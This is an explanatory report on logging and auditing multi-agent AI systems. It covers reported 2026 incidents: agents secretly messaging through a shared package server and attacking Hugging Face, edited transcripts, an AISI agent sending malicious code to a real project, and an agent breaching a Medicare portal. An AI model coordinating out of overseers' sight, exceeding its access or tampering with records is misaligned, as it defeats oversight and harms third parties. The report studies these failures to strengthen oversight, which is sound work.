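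The scenario is hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues had generative AI propose threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and a specialist reviewed the results. The scenario shows how logs could fragment, but not how often this happens.

Copying all the logs to a central store would help, but the scenario includes more problems there. One machine's clock is three seconds fast and another's is two seconds slow. The machines send their logs in batches every 30 seconds, so events can arrive out of order. To save space, the operator keeps only 10% of the agents' ordinary output, which amounts to 100,000 lines a minute.

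Clock differences and delivery delays matter less than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The steps in the table are at least 40 seconds apart, so a five-second clock difference can't change their order. Late delivery doesn't change the time written on a line, so an auditor can sort the lines afterwards. Sampling, however, loses lines permanently. If each of the five steps wrote one line to the output being sampled, and the software chose lines independently, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none survived and a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) that all did. A test environment can avoid this loss with little storage, since the full output comes to about 29 GB a day at 200 bytes a line.

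Even in a complete log, some patterns are visible only when the entries are grouped by the right field. In another constructed example from Nguyen and colleagues, 20 user accounts send 100 forbidden requests within five minutes, spread across 45 agents. These requests make up about 1% of each agent's traffic, below the 3% that would trigger an alarm. Pooling the logs doesn't help, because the rate for the whole group is also about 1%. The pattern appears only when the requests are grouped by account, which shows that each account made exactly five.

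### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. But they could all install software from the same internal package server, which didn't separate its users' activity.

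Some agents noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to METR, many of the agents' tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

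Agents could write to the board with only the permission to install packages. A sandbox log could contain every one of these connections and still show only permitted use of a permitted server. The messages were on the server, outside all the sandboxes.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to discover the problem. Agents were already leaving messages on the package server on 26 June, when one first gained administrator access to it. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access and, on 6 July, switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages on the old one. OpenAI allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the following evening agents had set up two new boards. METR and Redwood received only one transcript from before the switch.

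The investigators worked from two main sources. The first was OpenAI's copy of the part of the server's cache that contained the main board, which held about 20 million entries. Some 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files, which the investigators reassembled into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, leaving a few thousand items unclassified. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning.

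OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample can't show what share of the board's users joined the attack, because it leaves out users who didn't. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone.

To check how complete this set was, METR and Redwood drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This is a good test because it compares two records made in different places, but a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. Even 98 matches would be compatible with a true share of about 93%.

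Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some had gaps where a container had been reset, and others ended early. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The copy of the main board didn't include messages that agents sent through other parts of the package server or through outside services. Agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The changes appeared small, but the investigators couldn't rule out others they had missed.

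There was no common timeline either. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR and Redwood reconstructed the action times and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

**Who asked whom.** The agents chose their own names on the board. The investigators at first mistook part of one agent's name for the name of a project phase, and noticed the error only on their third visit. They also had to reconstruct delegations from message text. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. No person had authorised these delegations, so a search for delegation identifiers would have found nothing.

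Access to the board strongly predicted what an agent did. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026, web edition) reports that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A list of the agents that had read the board would therefore have given OpenAI a good first set of suspects.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and used about $400,000 of model credits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, the whole set came to about 3.9 billion tokens, or roughly three billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 100 working years to read it.

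The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which introduced the errors expected of model-based readers. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier that sorted messages by topic separated two of the categories so unreliably that the investigators merged them. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly.

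Another problem was that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysis agents. METR notes that the analysis agents often took the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception, though it found no specific case of lying. Using another vendor's model for part of the reading would have provided a check, although two models can miss the same things.

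### Two accounts of the same incident

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page report from METR and Redwood. The two reports agree on the central facts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other companies' systems. But the reports use different terms, which readers have to match up. OpenAI calls the main model IM1, according to *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026), while METR calls it HPIM.

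OpenAI's account covers more of the history. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first emerged in May, and that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. METR and Redwood examined the agents' messages and reasoning in much greater detail, but had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

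OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR and Redwood have not confirmed this claim. METR considers it likely that one kind of production safeguard, the classifiers for cyberattacks, would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't test this. OpenAI had switched those classifiers off to measure what the models could do, so they gave no protection during the test.

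Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* criticises the outside team for covering only a "narrow slice" of the episode and relying on unreliable AI investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed were from 7 July or later. The review excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

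OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR took no payment beyond the free model credits, and says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also says it considered whether its conduct might discourage other companies from inviting investigators when it negotiated the text. These limits do little to weaken the findings about the board, which rest on two large sets of records, but they mean METR and Redwood can't settle whether OpenAI should have acted earlier. OpenAI (2026) says the security company CrowdStrike has helped it check its understanding of what happened on the networks, but CrowdStrike did so as OpenAI's adviser.

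OpenAI's monitoring didn't identify the attack while it was under way. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company found out it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

### An alert on outgoing traffic at AISI

AISI responded faster during a test in the same month. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

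The hour is the time from alert to containment. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before the alert, so the response accounted for less than 2% of the incident's duration. Faster detection would have shortened the incident much more than a faster response. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

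The network sensor didn't need to read any messages, because the use of Tor was unusual in itself. Use of the board at OpenAI didn't stand out in this way, because every agent connected to the package server as part of its normal work. AISI also had 122 runs to review, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents, so the two cases can't show how much of the difference in speed was due to monitoring.

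AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they did not escape from their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, it found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent events.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Perfect isolation between AISI's own machines would not have prevented this, because the agents were connected through an outside website.

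### Constraint or monitoring

These incidents support the view that companies should put less effort into monitoring agents and more into limiting what they can do. A limit can work even if nobody understands the agents' messages. If agents at OpenAI had been able to read from the package server but not write to it, they couldn't have used it as a message board. Monitoring requires someone to recognise a problem among thousands of harmless events, and in both incidents people recognised it late.

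An operator can block only the routes it knows about. OpenAI fixed one flaw in the package server and replaced the server, but within days agents were exchanging messages again by means the fix hadn't covered, and they had several other routes available. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes that preventive measures will be misconfigured or bypassed, and that detection then limits how long an intruder remains. Constraints can also defeat the purpose of a test. AISI, for example, had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker could.

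Constraints also make monitoring easier, so there is less reason to choose between them. If an agent's task requires four addresses and the sandbox refuses all others, an attempt to reach a fifth is worth investigating. With open internet access, the same connection would be one of thousands. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* treats a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign that someone is trying to plant instructions in an agent. It is therefore best to close every link the task doesn't need, then monitor both the remaining links and the refusals. AISI and OpenAI are both adopting tighter network controls and more monitoring.

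Firms can't cut off communication between agents in a working multi-vendor system because the agents need it to do their work. The insurer has to let its claims agent write to the estimator. It can still limit what a message can trigger, for example by requiring a person to approve any decision to waive an inspection.

Firms also need a way to stop agents once monitoring has detected a problem. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends one rehearsed action that revokes an agent's credentials, shuts down its containers, cuts its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. The insurer could do this to its own claims agent but not to the estimator. The shutdown also would not remove anything the agent had left elsewhere, such as the accounts that later agents reused in AISI's test.

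### What a multi-agent test environment would need

Anyone building a test environment for groups of agents should start by listing the services that more than one agent can reach, including package servers, caches, databases and outside websites. The operator can check each service by writing a unique string to it from one sandbox and trying to read the string from another. If all the sandboxes have the same settings, testing one pair is enough. If the second sandbox can read the string, the operator can give each agent its own copy of the service, make the service read-only, or accept it as a channel and record it. The check will miss any way of writing to a service that the operator doesn't think to try, so monitoring is still necessary.

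The shared service should record each item on its channel, including the content, the agent that wrote it, and every agent that read it. Reads matter as much as writes because an agent can act on a message without replying. These entries also help establish the order of events, since an agent must write an item before another can read it. A recorder that numbers events as they arrive can establish much of the remaining order.

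Like any log used as evidence, this record should be tamper-evident and out of the agents' reach, and it must survive container resets. The operator should also copy the evidence before repairing anything. If OpenAI had copied the old package server's contents before 6 July, investigators could have examined the earlier messages.

Most of the agents on OpenAI's board ran the same model, and they often understood messages that contained very little context. METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents from different vendors might coordinate less easily or write more explicitly, but only a test with several vendors' models can settle this.

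The tests also need a comparison, so the operator could give the same tasks to groups with and without a shared channel, then count the actions in each that go beyond the agents' instructions. Some tasks should be impossible. METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. Both organisations think this contributed to the agents' behaviour, although AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed.

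In a study of coordination, the sample size is the number of separate groups. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board influenced one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200. An operator would need about 300 separate groups to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that arises in 1% of groups. With 45 agents in each group, that is 13,500 agents, and every group would need its own copy of each shared service.

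The estimating firm may refuse to run its agent in the insurer's sandbox, since the insurer could then inspect how the agent works. Each firm could instead keep its agent in its own sandbox and connect it to the others through test accounts. Before the test, the firms would have to agree on shared identifiers and on who may read which logs.

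## What to keep, who may read it, and what the law requires

Firms that want to audit their agents have to decide in advance how much of each exchange to keep. Many deployments can store everything cheaply, but reading it is expensive, and somebody has to protect the customer data, business secrets and working credentials that the archive will contain.

### Storage for one deployment

Suppose the insurer's claims agents start 10,000 jobs a day, and each job produces 20 spans across all the firms involved. A span without content (only names, times and identifiers) takes about 1 kB. A span with content (instructions, messages and results) takes about 20 kB, mostly because each model call repeats much of the earlier conversation. These figures are assumptions, but the total of 400 kB per job with content is close to the median trace in AgentChaosBench, which has 108,000 tokens, or roughly 430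 kB at four bytes per token.

Storage = jobs per day × spans per job × bytes per span × days kept

| Record | One day | Six months (183 days) | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without content | 0.2 GB | 37 GB | 73 GB |
| With content | 4 GB | 732 GB | 1,460 GB |

Six months of complete records would fit on a large laptop's disk and cost about $15 a month to store, assuming a price of $0.02 per GB per month. A searchable logging service might charge a hundred times as much, which is still only $1,500 a month.

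Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractically expensive to retain and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call its agents made. For a deployment of this size, only the processing cost is likely to be a problem. A language model that read every trace once would process about 1.1 billion tokens a day. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $32,000 a month, more than 2,000 times the cost of basic storage.

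OpenAI's review also costs far more than storing the data would, at a much larger scale. The company is reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for unintended actions by its agents. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the review costs more than US$500,000 a day and occupies about 7,000 GPUs. That is more than $15 million a month, whereas storing 50 petabytes at the price assumed above would cost $1 million a month.

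The insurer can therefore afford to keep the text of every message and read only what a dispute requires. Privacy and confidentiality are stronger reasons than cost to keep less.

### Ways to keep less

The table applies four policies to the same deployment. Sampling here means keeping a random 1% of jobs in full and nothing from the rest. Capture by risk level means keeping the text for the riskiest 10% of jobs and only spans without content for the others.

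| Policy | Six months of storage | Chance of having the text of one particular exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | 732 GB | Nearly 100% |
| Random sampling | 7 GB | 1% |
| Capture by risk level | 106 GB | Nearly 100% if the firm rated the job as risky, otherwise zero |
| Hashes, with each text held by its owner | 38 GB shared, plus the owners' copies | Depends on the owner |

With **random sampling**, if a firm keeps a share p of its jobs and the same kind of harmful exchange occurs m times, the chance that it kept at least one is:

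1 − (1 − p)^m

| Share of jobs kept | One harmful exchange | Ten harmful exchanges | Exchanges needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

These are only the chances that a record exists, and somebody still has to notice the harm in it. As a precedent for agents, Srikumar and Nguyen point to network monitoring, where operators learned to log perhaps one packet in 1,000. That rate is enough to estimate how much traffic each customer sends, but it would give the insurer only one chance in 1,000 of finding the bumper quote.

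Sampling leaves fewer complete records when several firms do it independently. If the insurer, the estimating firm and the parts firm each keep a random 10% of jobs, all three will keep only 0.1% of jobs in common. To avoid this, the insurer can choose which jobs to keep and mark them with the recording flag in `traceparent`, and the other two can follow it. The insurer would then control how much evidence exists about its own requests, so the other firms should treat the flagged jobs as the minimum to keep.

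**Capture by risk level** depends on how the firm defines risk. If the insurer kept text only for payments above €5,000, it would have no text for a €1,300 bumper. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) recommends a higher standard of evidence for agents that can move money, modify records, send external messages or reach production systems. The claims agent writes to another company, so the higher standard would apply to its messages whatever the amount. Classifying agents by what they can do is safer than classifying jobs by their expected content, because a job can change after it starts.

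**Keeping hashes** leaves each text with the firm that owns it. The insurer stores only the spans without their content and a 32-byte hash of every text, so it can't search the texts for other waived inspections. This approach also needs a contract that sets how long the owner must keep its copy.

### What protecting the logs costs an investigator

The claim number in `msg-301` identifies a customer to anyone with access to the insurer's files. The estimator's trace may contain the firm's labour rates and its instructions to its model, which a competitor would like to know. Credentials can end up in web addresses, tool results and error messages. Anyone who reads or steals an archive that joins all these records gets more information than any of the firms would normally share.

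**Redaction** removes sensitive details before anyone stores or reads a message. It should always remove the secret part of a credential, because an investigator needs to know which credential an agent used but almost never needs the secret itself. Names and claim numbers are harder to handle, because if the software deletes them, the auditor can't connect two messages about the same customer. Replacing each with a consistent pseudonym preserves the connection, but the firms have to share the secret key that generates the pseudonyms, or each firm will produce different ones.

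Redaction software also misses some personal details and removes some text that auditors need. If each job contained ten personal details and the software detected 99% of them, it would still leave 1,000 a day in the archive. If the parts firm treated its product descriptions as trade secrets, the software might remove "with parking sensors", the words that explain the mistake.

**Access rules** keep the evidence intact but slow the investigator down. The insurer could let its auditors see times and identifiers freely, but require a second person's approval before they open any message text and record each time they do. This works for investigating a known claim, but less well for finding out whether the same mistake affected other customers, because the auditors would have to open thousands of messages about people who have not complained.

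**Short retention** offers the most certain protection, because nobody can leak text that no longer exists. But it leaves less evidence for anyone who discovers a problem late, as the assessor did in the bumper claim. A firm can reduce this loss by deleting only the text early and keeping spans and hashes longer. It can also suspend deletion when somebody reports a problem, provided the report arrives before the text is deleted.

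**A trusted third party** could read the estimating firm's internal trace and the parts firm's price records without showing either firm the other's records. The insurer couldn't fully check the finding, so it would have to trust the third party's competence and honesty. The terms of the arrangement also matter. OpenAI, for example, had the right to redact the METR report. An outside reader would probably cost more than the €550 at stake in the bumper claim, so access rules and a retention period of several months make more sense for that claim. The fee might be worth paying in a dispute over thousands of quotes.

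### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The explicit logging rules in the EU's AI Act cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

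Claw Times notes that Article 12 prescribes neither a format nor specific fields. The one exception is a list of minimum log contents for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires of them.

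None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Guides written before July 2026 may still give that August as the deadline.

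The bumper claim would probably fall outside these rules even after 2027. Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for people in life and health insurance, not estimates for car repairs.

If the same firms used their agents to price health insurance instead, the insurer would have to keep its agent's logs. These could well include the messages the agent sent and received, since those help people monitor the system. But the Act has no separate rule for messages between two firms' agents and does not require the firms to use a shared identifier. The insurer has no duty to keep the other firm's internal trace because it does not control it. The other firm has its own logging duty only if it is also the provider or deployer of a high-risk system.

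The Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, even if they are established outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Data-protection limits

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a firm may collect personal data only for specified purposes, may keep only what those purposes require, and must delete or anonymise it once they no longer require it. The GDPR sets no maximum number of days. Replacing names with pseudonyms lowers the privacy risk, but the GDPR still covers the log if the firm can reverse the replacement.

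datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. It is a useful baseline for logs that Article 12 requires, although Articles 19 and 26 both make an exception where data-protection law provides otherwise. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the full text of every message, because Article 12 doesn't demand that. For the bumper claim, with no duty under the AI Act, the insurer would need its own justification for any period it chose. Handling complaints and legal claims is a plausible one, and the GDPR lets a firm refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim.

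Firms may overlook that the GDPR also lets customers ask for a copy of their personal data, which may include what two companies' agents wrote about them. A firm that receives such a request must be able to find those messages and remove other people's details before sending the copy.

### Standards and US state law

Standards could set the format that the AI Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI, includes a control on recording event logs but no format for messages between companies. ISO/IEC 24970, a more specific standard on AI system logging, was in draft in 2025. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

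Standards for agent identity are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents and invited comments. The paper creates no obligations, and even a finished standard would bind firms only if a law or contract required it.

In the book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) propose a record closer to what the insurer needs. It traces information from its source to the resulting action, with minimum fields at each stage and one entry for every handoff between agents. The claims agent's request and the estimator's quote would each get an entry. No authority requires such a record.

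California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These reports are some help to a regulator, but the Act does not set audit rules for ordinary businesses, and it does not require the insurer or the estimating firm to keep their agents' messages.

### Making another firm hand over its logs

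A contract is the most practical route. The insurer's contract with the estimating firm could list the fields to record, set a retention period, and require the firm to suspend deletion within a day of a complaint and hand over the relevant records within a week. The insurer has no contract with the parts firm, so it also needs a clause requiring the estimating firm to demand the same terms from its suppliers.

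The AI Act provides some support for such agreements. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. An outside agent that answers requests over A2A might count as such a service, but the article doesn't mention agents.

A regulator can sometimes demand logs that a customer can't. Under Article 21, a provider must give the competent authority access to a high-risk system's logs after a reasoned request, but only if the provider controls them. The insurer might still never see the logs, because they go to the authority.

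**Courts** in different countries have different powers to order disclosure. In a US federal lawsuit, a party can subpoena documents from a company that isn't involved in the case, while many European courts order only the disclosure of specific documents. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not losses from an overpriced quote. A court can't recover a log that the firm lawfully deleted before the dispute began.

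### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had the agent's records, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, had the breached server, but neither had the whole record. Firms in a multi-vendor system have the same problem, although this case did not involve messages between two agents.

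OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model on research questions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one question was about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the answer, gained access to non-public parts of a portal, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

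Most accounts date the breach to 18 June, but it was already early on 19 June in Canberra. The table uses Australian dates. Every row but the last comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The last row comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

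| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

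OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it sent the email. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to give notice even with partial information. If a law had required notice within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by about day 57 instead of day 83. Most of the delay came before the discovery, when OpenAI had the records but had not yet found the incident in them.

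Services Australia did not detect the breach either. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government said its investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

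A short retention period would have made the investigation harder. With 30-day retention, Services Australia would have deleted the relevant server log entries before OpenAI had documented the incident. With 90-day retention, the entries would have lasted until 17 September, a week after the email but five days before the agency first asked for details. With six-month retention, they would have lasted until December. A retention period therefore has to be long enough for somebody to discover a problem and tell the other party, and for that party to react.

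The agency could confirm the flaw by testing its own server, but it depended partly on OpenAI to learn everything the agent had done. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but said in a public statement on 29 September that the model had retrieved credentials. An agency needs to replace stolen credentials immediately, so 19 days is a long time to have the wrong information.

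OpenAI's records were not enough on their own either. Its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI could list what they retrieved, but said it was unclear how much of it should have been accessible, because that depended on the access policies of the agency behind the system. An investigator needed OpenAI's records to establish what the agents did and the agency's policies to establish whether they were allowed to do it.

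The agent had live internet access and lacked the usual safeguards, which were good reasons to keep a full record and have somebody check it. The task alone would have looked harmless under a logging policy based on risk, because looking up public spending figures sounds like routine research.

None of the usual ways of obtaining another firm's logs clearly applied. Services Australia had not hired the agent, so it had no service contract with an audit clause. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, disclosing such an intrusion was entirely up to the AI company. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, but it chose when to do so.

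In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one, that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Another suggests protections for companies that report, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use information that firms share about cyber incidents. Such protections might lead companies to report earlier, but would restrict what authorities can do with the reports.

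The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create a new regulator and penalties. It is considering six obligations for AI companies, including rapid notification and independent evaluation of their models. None of the six expressly gives an affected organisation the right to see the agent's logs. Under a notification rule alone, Services Australia would learn sooner which of its own records to save, but it would still have to ask OpenAI for the transcript.
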